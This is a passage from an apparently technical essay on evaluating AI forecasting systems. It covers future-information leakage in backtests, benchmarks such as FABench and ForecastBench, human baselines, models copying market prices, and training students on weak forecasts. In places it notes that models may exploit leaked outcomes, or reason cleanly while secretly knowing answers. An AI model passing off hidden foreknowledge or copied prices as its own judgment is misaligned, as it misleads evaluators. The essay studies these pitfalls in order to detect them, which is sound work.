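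Even after every page with later information is removed, today's search engine can reveal later events through the order of its results. In *Pitfalls*, a Google search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned articles on American electoral procedure, although the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A forecaster working at the time would not have had these hints. Word-matching search and ranking with an older model both avoid most of this problem, but may find worse articles.

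Filters can introduce a bias of their own. Suppose an article predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later added a correction. The filter removes the whole article, including the misleading prediction that a forecaster at the time would have read. The remaining evidence then points toward the right answer more often than the full evidence did at the time.

### Questions shaped by their answers

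A 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could appear in a 2025 backtest only because she had died. Had she still been alive, the question would have stayed open until 2026. A model that can work out when the test is taking place can therefore infer the answer without forecasting. *Pitfalls* reports this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues collected for a 2024 study of AI forecasting, and in at least 10% of another dataset. Researchers can avoid it by keeping only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

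Questions that an AI writes from news articles have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in Dai and colleagues' *Daily Oracle*, a benchmark of this kind, is whether a body will be found in a trash can on one particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. *Pitfalls* measures how much such wording gives away by training a small language model from 2021, which could not have known the events, to predict the answers from the questions alone. The model's accuracy was as high as 80% on the benchmark's four-choice questions, where random guessing gives 25%. On yes-or-no questions written by people, where random guessing gives 50%, its accuracy was 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

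The way questions are selected can leak their answers even when the wording does not. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replayed resolved Polymarket questions against a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. Their database returns only items written before the forecast date, which is a strong defense against leaked text. But they chose the questions by having an AI judge search the archive for evidence supporting the outcome that later occurred, and they kept only the 216 questions where that evidence was strong.

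Searching the archive improved eight of the nine models tested, lowering Qwen3-32B's Brier score, for example, from 0.234 to 0.179. Wang and colleagues object that such a set favors questions that can already be answered from the archive. It leaves out upsets, where the evidence available at the time was misleading and a sensible forecaster would have been wrong. Without them, a model that trusts whatever it reads scores better than it should.

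### Leaks peculiar to weak supervision

Each weak label needs a timestamp no later than its question's forecast date, because a later label can reflect news that came out after that date. Suppose the evidence on 1 July supports a 40% chance of some event, and by 20 July the news will have moved the right forecast to either 90% or 10%. A good forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24 on 1 July and 0.09 on 20 July. If researchers collect human labels on 20 July for a question dated 1 July, the weak supervisor looks far better than it is. The student also learns from labels that reflect three extra weeks of news, and it can use that news on any test question about the same period.

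It is easy to choose a small supervisor with a later training cutoff than the larger model it supervises, since the newest small models are often more recent than the large model under study. If the supervisor remembers the outcomes of the training questions, its labels are close to those outcomes, so the student is in effect trained on outcomes and its PGR is pushed toward 1. If the supervisor remembers the outcomes of the test questions, its own test score improves, which lowers the PGR. In the first invented example of the previous section, improving the supervisor's test score from 0.180 to 0.160 in this way would reduce the PGR from 0.5 to −0.5, although the student is no worse.

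Training on outcomes teaches a model what happened as well as how to forecast. *Pitfalls* describes a model that learns who won an election and then must predict the winners of the primaries that came before it. The student sees only people's forecasts, so the outcome-trained model may beat it by knowing more about events rather than by having better judgment. The forecast dates of all test questions should come after the last training question has resolved, and the fixed set of articles that every model receives should cover the intervening period. If the outcome-trained model is allowed to search the web during training, search results that reveal answers are an even bigger problem, because training rewards the model for finding them.

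Probes have a similar weakness. Here, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read the model's own estimate of an event's likelihood from its internal activations. If they train it on events that the model has read about, the probe can do well by detecting memory of the event, and will then be useless for events that haven't happened. If the model has read about the test events too, the probe will seem to prove that the model has hidden judgment. The model's written answers won't expose the problem, given how clean the reasoning was in Li and colleagues' experiment. Researchers should train and test probes only on events after the model's release.

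### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot that it called superhuman. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, had GPT-4o search for news, list reasons on both sides and give a probability. On 177 Metaculus questions about events after GPT-4o's stated cutoff, the bot was right 87.7% of the time and the human crowd 87.0%. This was a backtest, run after the questions had resolved, and the main protection against leaked answers was a date limit on articles.

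FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting, published *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* within days and declared its conflict of interest. It reported that Danny Halawi, who had led the 2024 study mentioned above, failed to reproduce the result on other questions. It also pointed to signs that later information had contaminated the data, and noted that the bot beat the crowd only after the researchers had adjusted the bot's probabilities but not the crowd's.

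*AI forecasting in 2026*, a later review of such claims, reports that the bot's Brier score was 0.0999 before the adjustment and 0.0934 after it, against 0.0952 for the crowd. Lower scores are better, so the adjustment moved the bot from behind the crowd to ahead of it. The adjustment was Platt scaling, which moves probabilities toward or away from 50% along a fitted curve.

The announcement also led with accuracy, which counts forecasts of 51% and 99% as equally right when the event happens. The lead of 0.7 percentage points was half the stated margin of error of 1.4. Phan and colleagues used "superhuman" to mean roughly as accurate as a crowd, because crowds beat most individuals. A lead this small could have come from leaked articles, the one-sided adjustment or chance. Nobody has shown that leaks produced the result, and more backtesting with the same search tools could not have shown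 which explanation was right.

### FABench, a backtest with stronger defenses

FABench, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, closes most of these routes. Its 287 yes-or-no questions are all posed as of 1 July 2026 and cover subjects from central banks to film openings. AI agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 come from Polymarket.

Many of the questions concern scheduled announcements. One asks whether the first official estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The statistics office resolved it by publishing the estimate on 13 August. The quarter was already over on 1 July, but nobody outside the office had the figure, and a question's eligibility depends on when the information becomes public. A fixed rule sets each threshold from numbers available on the forecast date, so the question writer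 can't adjust it to fit the outcome.

The forecasting models research each question in two sources. The first is an archive of 20.1 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026, together with 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood on that date. Its search matches words and uses statistics only from the archive, so later events can't affect the ranking. The second is a live web search with Google's date filter on. The system fetches each page, replaces any Wikipedia page with its old version, rejects prediction-market sites and passes everything else to an AI reviewer. The models never see Google's search titles and summaries, because Google writes them today.

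FABench's reviewer sees the page and the forecast date but not the question or the answer, because a reviewer with access to the answer could bias the evidence. The filter in Agentic Time Machine, another backtest, does see the answer. It once withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result. FABench's reviewer rejects a whole page if any part of the article reveals later events or if its timing remains unclear. In the runs that used only web search, it withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, counting a page each time a search returned it. The review cost about $1,200 across all experiments.

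To estimate how often the reviewer was wrong, Wang and colleagues had it judge 3,087 pages a second time with more reasoning. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of them. On 14 pages (0.5%), the first review missed what the second judged to be a leak. Because the same AI model made both judgments, it could have missed the same leaks twice, and this figure would not include them. A human check of a few hundred pages would be more informative.

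DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called up about 250 pages per question, so at a rate of 0.5%, around one leaked page per question would have reached it, counting repeats. The archive gives a way to estimate how much such pages help, since its text can't contain anything from after 1 July. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on an index from 0 to 100, and the table gives the equivalent Brier scores. Some models declined or failed to answer a few questions, so the scores in a row don't always cover the same questions.

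| Model | No tools | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.189 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.205 |
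| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

All eight models did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, by about 0.007 on average. Some of this advantage must be legitimate, because the web includes company and regulator pages that a news archive lacks, and the advantage was largest on technology, health and culture, where such pages matter most. Even if it were all leakage, 0.007 would hardly affect a comparison between a strong model and a weak one, but it would cast doubt on a claim to have passed the human level. In the second invented example of the previous section, the student beat the best humans by only 0.005, and the archive alone is the safer source for a margin that small.

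The archive does not protect against hindsight in the questions. Wang and colleagues disclose that some of the agents writing the questions could see the outcomes. In the first round, which covered geopolitics, sports, culture, weather and part of health, the agents searched the open web while they wrote. In the second round, they worked from sources dated before 1 July.

The deadlines raise the same problem as the Queen's hundredth birthday. Some run to the end of 2026, but the set includes only questions that had settled by 17 September. A question about whether something will happen by December can usually settle by September only if it has happened, so the answer is yes. This may be one reason 62% of the questions resolved yes. A model would need the approximate date of the test to exploit this pattern. The GPT models had access to the date because they ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool,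 which includes it in their input. It is unknown whether any model exploited the pattern. Even so, researchers who borrow the method should drop questions whose deadlines had not passed and remove the date from the model's input.

### Checks anyone can run

A model forecasting without tools relies on what it learned in training. If it does far better than background knowledge should allow, its training data probably included the answers. The best FABench model without tools, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.202 against 0.25 for a constant 50%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the models appears to have learned the outcomes. A better baseline is a constant forecast at the actual frequency of yes answers, which is 62% for FABench and scores 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. The researchers did make this comparison on an earlier set of questions, posed as of 1 March 2026. On the 110 questions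 that resolved first, three models without search scored about the same as the constant.

A model that had memorized 10 of the 287 outcomes would improve its average score by only about 0.007, so the average can hide a few such cases. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, which leaves almost no buffer before the forecast date, so its lead without tools could come from skill or from a few memorized outcomes. Checking for memorization means looking through the individual forecasts for near-certain answers to questions that informed people considered open.

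The second comparison is between accuracy before and after the training cutoff, since a model that relies on memory should do worse on questions that resolve after it. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, had six models answer 3,000 Polymarket questions without search. They compared questions that resolved by the end of 2024 with those that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward, and left out the six months between as a buffer. Their four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on the earlier questions and between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later ones, so accuracy did not drop suddenly.

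That is only limited reassurance. Three of the four Claude models have listed cutoffs after 30 June 2025, one as late as January 2026, so some of the later questions fell inside their training periods. A test that covers several models has to start after the latest cutoff among them. Averages can also hide memorization, because models remember prominent events best. When the researchers sorted markets by trading volume, the most traded were no harder to forecast than the least traded in the earlier period but became harder in the later one. Running the comparison separately for well-known and obscure events is therefore more sensitive than pooling them.

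Researchers can also check the model's reasoning and search results for foreknowledge. Alur and colleagues had an AI judge look for signs such as the past tense in a passage about events after the forecast date. They then checked 502 cases by hand. The judge had flagged 81, of which 16 were real leaks, and had missed another 9. Dropping every flagged forecast moved the system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, which suggests that leaks contributed little, though the judge's misses leave a good many leaks in the data. Reasoning without signs of foreknowledge is even weaker evidence that the model didn't know the answer, as the experiment on simulated ignorance showed. When a check does find foreknowledge, it usually identifies the page responsible, and researchers can then block that site.

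The most convincing check is to repeat the test on events that have not happened. Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets for a week in August 2025. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111, a difference too small to distinguish from chance on so few questions. Without search, the same system scored 0.361, much worse than a constant 50% forecast, which shows how hard current events are for a model that doesn't know the answers. In their larger backtest, the system was slightly behind the market, at 0.126 against 0.111, so the live result gives no sign that leaks had improved the backtest score. However, all 64 markets closed within 11 days, so they provide little evidence about longer horizons.

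In the live version of a weak-to-strong test, researchers should freeze the student, its supervisor, the outcome-trained model and the controls, and record timestamped forecasts from all of them and from the human forecasters before any of the events happen. If the student's lead over its supervisor is much smaller than in the backtest, leakage is the first thing to suspect. The live questions need to resemble the backtest questions in topic and horizon, since harder questions could also shrink the lead.

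## Measuring the best human forecasters

Before claiming that a student forecasts beyond human level, researchers have to decide which human forecasts count as the best. The candidates are a single expert, the median of a group, a team that discusses its forecasts, and the price on a prediction market. AI systems now score so close to the best people that a slightly weak baseline can make a system appear to beat them when it doesn't.

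### One person, a median, a team or a price

A single forecaster is the simplest baseline and the least stable. In spring 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer the same 99 questions and ranked them on a scale where 0 is the average accuracy of all participants, including bots. The professionals' averages ran from 18.6 to 25.3, but the margins of error of the top and bottom scorers overlapped, so luck may explain much of the order. Researchers should therefore choose a forecaster by past record, because picking the best of the ten after seeing the scores rewards that luck. Metaculus chooses its professionals by past record, and it chooses the ten bots it compares with them by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer.

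The median of a group is steadier, but comparing it with a single AI forecast can be unfair to the AI system. A reader raised this objection under an earlier ForecastBench update from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, because one model's forecast was compared with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Researchers can easily fix this by sampling a model several times or combining several models. But a larger group is not always better, for bots or for people. The ten best bots of summer 2026 nearly matched the professionals, while the median of all 274 bots did far worse. When Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench, the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and clearly worse than the median superforecaster.

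Members of a team can also share information, which separate forecasters combined by a median do not. If one member knows that a court has postponed a hearing, the whole team can use that fact, whereas in a median it changes only one forecast out of many. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast*, its July 2026 reply to the ForecastBench results, that teams consistently beat individuals in randomized trials. The company has an interest in this claim, but information sharing is a plausible reason for teams to do better, and Metaculus lets its professionals see and comment on one another's forecasts.

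Market prices are free to collect and always up to date, but their quality varies. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A price on a market with few traders may be little better than one person's guess, so Karger and colleagues take their questions from the more actively traded markets.

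Researchers also have to decide whether people may revise their forecasts. Metaculus has one score that averages accuracy over the whole time a question is open and another that counts only the forecast standing at a single moment. The second score suits a weak-supervision test better because the first gives people credit for keeping up with the news. A student model that forecasts once would lose to a person who revises for a month, even if the model's judgment were better.

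Forecasters who share a deadline can still have slightly different information. Metaculus gives its professionals three days per question and opens the question to bots only for the last 90 minutes. A professional who answered on the first day and never updated the forecast would be relying on older news than the bots. Asking everyone to confirm their forecasts in the final hours would remove most of that difference.

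### ForecastBench and the 2024 superforecasters

ForecastBench takes its market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates its dataset questions from fixed templates and regularly updated statistics, such as protest counts, share prices and interest rates. Each round now has 250 of each. For every market question, forecasters see the market's price from the day the question set was drawn up, ten days before forecasts are due.

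The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered a set of questions on 21 July 2024 and have not updated their forecasts since. Today's AI systems answer none of the same questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares the two groups by measuring each against the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that recomputes the benchmark's market scores, gives the results. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.0830, which was 0.0173 better than the market price on the due date (0.1003). The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, beat the market by 0.0220 on its own, later questions.

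This comparison is valid only if beating the market was equally hard in both periods. A lead of 0.022 over today's prices is more impressive than it looks if traders have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, and less impressive if the markets on which Cassi was tested were thinner. Dominus checked whether the mix of easy and hard questions in the 2024 round had inflated the superforecasters' lead, and found that correcting for it changed the lead by only 0.0006.

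The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute calculated a p-value for each system, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call two forecasters different only if the p-value is below 0.05.

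Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone. The institute puts more weight on these than on dataset questions, where a model gains a lot from looking up how often something has happened before. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions.

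A p-value of 0.41 does not show that two forecasters are equal, because too few questions can produce the same result. The superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions, which count as much toward the overall score as their 521 resolved dataset questions. The institute warned that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

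The published scores contain another trap. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and a constant 50% forecast scores 50:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

Here d is a forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over the benchmark's whole pool of questions. The superforecasters' d has stayed at −0.0173, but C rose from about 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' index therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Cassi's August score of 76.6 is higher than their August index, but comparing it with their April index would wrongly suggest that people were still ahead.

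### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied within about a week that the institute had compared improving machines with human forecasts from a single point in time. It said the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and had hardly updated, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. The objection about updating matters less for testing elicitation, where everyone should forecast once, on the same date, than for deciding whose forecasts to buy. The objection about working alone is stronger, because taking the median of 39 people's forecasts cancels much of their individual error but doesn't add the facts that a discussion would have brought out.

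The company also objected to the questions. Two of the institute's own examples of market questions were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both, so Cassi's lead on market questions may come partly from looking up data, which was supposed to be limited to dataset questions.

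Good Judgment then pointed to a Financial Times backtest that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its written reasoning shows that it relied on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability at 100%, the market in the low 90s and the AI at one point below 90%. These differences had little effect on the scores, since the superforecasters scored a perfect 0 on that decision and a market price of 92% would have scored 0.0064. A handful of rate decisions a year is too few to show whether the superforecasters' extra confidence came from insight or luck.

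The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no result appears to have come out by early December. Alexander (2026) still cited the July comparison in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November.

### Why copying the price looks like skill

Good Judgment's most serious objection was that some systems may just be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Prices already combine the judgment of many informed people, so a program can forecast well by copying them, with no knowledge of the world. On 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, copying the price that forecasters saw would have given a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

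ForecastBench ran its baseline models on identical questions with and without the market price, so the price's value can be measured. The table gives the August 2026 figures for market questions from Dominus, with the index converted back to a Brier score. The index adjusts for difficulty, so the superforecasters' score here is 0.060 instead of the 0.083 they scored on their own 57 questions.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
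|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price forecasters saw, copied | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the market price, the baseline models were barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. With it, they looked like respectable forecasters, but they would have scored better by copying the price. Someone who saw only the final scores could easily mistake the traders' judgment for the models' own.

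Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, and 442 of them were significantly worse than the market. The test used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than anything in the prompt, although the post describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown. On the main leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries, about three-quarters, did no better than copying the price in their prompt.

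Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median clearly beat the due-date price. Dominus calculated that, with so many entries, luck alone would put about two of them ahead. After a correction for the number of tests, neither lead is secure. These two are more credible because other people had singled them out before the test.

The superforecasters could also see the market price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The superforecasters still beat the market price, so a forecaster can use a price without merely repeating it.

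It is hard to tell from the forecasts alone whether a system copies the market price. On the market questions, one anonymous entry came within half a percentage point of the price 67% of the time. But about half of the prices were within five points of 0 or 100%, and independent forecasters often give almost the same number on such near-certain questions.

A better check is whether combining a forecast with the market price predicts more accurately than the price alone. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still know something that traders have missed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the little-known group Vaticinus Research, ran this kind of test on 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found that leading models added almost nothing to the price and that newer models added no more than older ones, while superforecasters added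 at least ten times as much. The superforecaster result should carry less weight than the comparison between models, because it comes from the single 2024 round and the preprint appeared in June, before the parity announcement.

Copied prices are a particular problem in a weak-supervision test. Suppose human forecasters see a market price, adjust it slightly and submit their forecasts as weak labels. If the student's prompt also includes the price, the easiest way for the student to match those labels is to repeat it. As an invented example, suppose individual forecasters score 0.100 on average, the price scores 0.085 and the outcome-trained model scores 0.080. A student that only learned to copy the price would score 0.085 and have a PGR of (0.100 − 0.085) / (0.100 − 0.080) = 0.75, which would look like a strong elicitation result.

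The simplest protection is to leave the market price out of every forecaster's prompt, including people's, and to block prediction-market sites from the search tools. The results should still include the price as a separate forecast. ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for forecasts made without the price, but according to Dominus the institute plans to retire it.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

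The Metaculus series avoids several of these problems. Its professionals answer new questions each season and can talk to one another. Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy them, though a bot could still look up a market on a similar question.

The team score compares the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, it is

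100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

so a negative score means the professionals were ahead. The last column of the table shows what each season's average would mean on one such question if the professionals had said 70%. The summer figures are from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals ahead by more than chance? | Bots' equivalent when professionals say 70% |
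|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8% |

The professionals won again in the summer, by 0.26 points per question, but two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). After four seasons with no clear improvement, the bots nearly caught up between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Good Judgment's July reply cited the professionals' lead in this series as "a large margin", which was a fair description of 2025 but out of date once the spring results appeared in September.

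The margin of error on the spring score was less than half as wide as in mid-2025, although the two seasons had about the same number of shared questions, 99 and 93. That means the bots were no longer making the large, scattered errors they had made earlier. Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

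Forecasters with similar average scores can perform differently from question to question. In the spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by wider margins. Logarithmic scoring gives a very large penalty for a confident mistake, so a few bad misses by the professionals could cancel many small wins. The professionals might have been further ahead on the same forecasts under the Brier score, which caps the penalty for any one question.

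Open tournaments give weaker evidence in the same direction. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen and had doubted AI's ability a year earlier, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

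Metaculus's results address much of Good Judgment's criticism. The professionals were up to date and free to cooperate, and the bots still scored within a fraction of a point of them. Alexander now writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. People may keep an advantage on conditional questions, such as how a given election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions.

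### What parity changes in the test

In 2024, even the best models trailed the superforecasters badly, so a student model was unlikely to beat the best people however well its supervisors elicited its judgment. Parity with the superforecasters removes that obstacle only for the strongest systems, which combine several models with elaborate search. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind these systems. A weak-supervision test usually trains a single model, which may still fall short of the best people even when trained on outcomes.

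The remaining margins are smaller than the differences between reasonable baselines. Cassi leads the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions by about 0.005 in Brier score. Using a ten-day-old price instead of a current one makes the baseline easier to beat by 0.008, and using the current price instead of the superforecasters' median makes it easier by 0.017. A system could therefore beat one human baseline and lose to another with the same forecasts.

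Researchers can get two human measurements from one group. On each test question, every member first records a private forecast without seeing a market price. The median of these forecasts measures what people achieve separately. The group then discusses the question and revises, and a student must beat the median of the final forecasts to count as "beyond-human". If the revised forecasts are much better than the private ones, a student that beats only the private median has probably gained from pooling what people already knew.

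New human forecasts are harder to interpret because the best forecasters now use AI. De Neufville says they rely on it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If a 2026 team consults a model like the one under test, its forecasts are no longer a measure of human judgment, and the student may be compared partly with its own predictions. Banning AI tools would give a cleaner human baseline, but a weaker one than people can now achieve. The best course is to have the team forecast a random half of the questions with AI and the other half without it, and to base any claim of beyond-human judgment on the unaided forecasts.

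A model can also beat human forecasters by reading more. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. A person can check an election table once pointed to it, so a weak supervisor can evaluate this kind of ability. If the people work from the same fixed set of articles as the models, a win for the model is much better evidence of superior judgment, though the people can't do research in their own way. Running the comparison both with and without this restriction shows how much of the student's lead comes from reading more.

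Researchers should record their choice of baseline before any test question resolves. If they wait for the scores, they can choose among a lone expert, the median of private forecasts, the median after discussion and a market price. A student that forecasts about as well as these baselines will probably beat at least one of them.

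## Training a model on weak forecasts and on real outcomes

The student and the outcome-trained model are copies of the same strong model, trained in the same way except that the student's labels are weak forecasts and the other copy's are real outcomes. The training questions resolved after the strong model was released, and researchers test both copies on questions from a later period.

Suppose a strong model comes out on 1 January 2026. Researchers choose training questions with forecast dates between January and May, all of which resolve by 30 June. The weak labels are human forecasts, each timestamped no later than its question's forecast date. Training runs in July, and the test questions have forecast dates from 1 August onwards. The copy trained on human forecasts could start in June, but waiting lets it learn from the same questions as the copy trained on outcomes.

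Researchers have to choose each forecast date without looking at when the question resolved, because the timing can reveal the answer. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain this problem in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. A question about whether a rocket will launch by a certain date resolves early only if the rocket launches. If the forecast date is always two weeks before resolution, a deadline that is still three months away shows that the rocket launched. Halawi and colleagues instead placed five forecast dates at widening intervals between a question's opening and its planned closing date, and dropped any that fell after resolution.

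### Turning a forecast into a training target

The simplest method is to show the model the question and the articles and train it to output a person's forecast. But people seldom explain their forecasts, so the model learns to answer without reasoning. It also learns the whole spread of human forecasts, so each answer it gives resembles that of one randomly chosen person. In the earlier example, where an event has a 70% chance and people's forecasts average 60%, a single answer would have an expected squared error of 0.02, the same as one person's forecast, while the average of many answers would have 0.01. Researchers should therefore train on the group's mean forecast or average many of the model's answers at test time.

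Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem. The model can reason in any way before giving a probability f, and the reward depends only on f. The student's reward is −(f − y)², where y is the human forecast. The outcome-trained model's reward is −(f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Most recent work on forecasting uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

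The way GRPO normalizes rewards can make a forecaster overconfident. The standard version, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's answers cluster around 90%. The higher answers in the group get slightly more reward than the lower ones when the event happens, and the lower answers get much more when it doesn't. Without the division, the rare large corrections outweigh the frequent small ones, and the model drifts down toward 70%, as it should. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all the corrections the same size, so seven in ten push upward and the model drifts toward 100%. Turtel and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide. A student trained on human forecasts is much less affected, because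 a forecast of 60% pulls its answers toward 60% whether they are above or below it.

In March 2026, Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a fine-tuning service, and the forecasting company Mantic published *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. They found that training was more stable with rewards based on the Brier score than with rewards based on the logarithm of the probability. The Brier penalty is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty for a forecast of 99.9% on an event that doesn't happen is 6.9, so a few such misses can dominate a round of training.

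Researchers also need a rule for when to stop training. Agreement with human forecasts on held-out questions is a poor guide, because it can keep improving while the student copies human errors. Accuracy on outcomes would be better, but a real weak supervisor wouldn't know the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues set the length of their training run in advance and used no held-out questions to adjust it. The length of a student's training should also be fixed in advance, based on trial runs that use a small model as the supervisor.

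### Human, crowd and small-model labels

Forecasting platforms already hold many human forecasts. Halawi and colleagues collected about 7.2 million of them, on 48,754 questions from five platforms, covering 2015 to 2024. Many questions were vague, personal or of little interest to others, and some were not yes-or-no. After filtering, 5,516 remained. These are now too old to train a current model, which has probably read the answers, but the platforms add new questions every week.

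With individual forecasts, researchers can choose whose judgments to train on. They could train one student on newcomers' forecasts and another on forecasts from people with good records, then compare the two students' accuracy. A crowd's average forecast is more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, which leaves the student less room to improve on it. The average is also available at any date because the platforms keep updating it. Market prices have the same advantages, but the student might find the price in the articles it reads and repeat it.

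Small models can label any number of questions at almost no cost, but their labels may contain little information. On the 914 test questions that Halawi and colleagues used, the human crowd had a Brier score of 0.149. Llama-2-13B, a small open-weight model from 2023, scored 0.226 without access to news, not much better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score. Small models have improved since then, but researchers should check that the one they choose does better than always forecasting the usual frequency of yes answers. If it doesn't, its labels contain almost no information about individual questions.

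### Why a weak label can teach more than an outcome

A single outcome is a poor estimate of how likely an event was. If an event has a 70% chance and people forecast 60%, a single outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of that chance, while the forecast has an error of only 0.01. Averaging the outcomes of n comparable questions reduces the error to 0.21/n, so 21 outcomes match the forecast and more than 21 are more accurate. Averaging more forecasts doesn't help, because they share the same 10-point bias.

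The number of outcomes needed depends heavily on the shared bias, b. In general it is p(1 − p)/b², where p is the true probability.

| Shared bias in the forecasts | Outcomes needed if the true probability is 70% | Outcomes needed if it is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 525 | 119 |
| 5 points | 84 | 19 |
| 10 points | 21 | 5 |
| 20 points | 5 | 1 |

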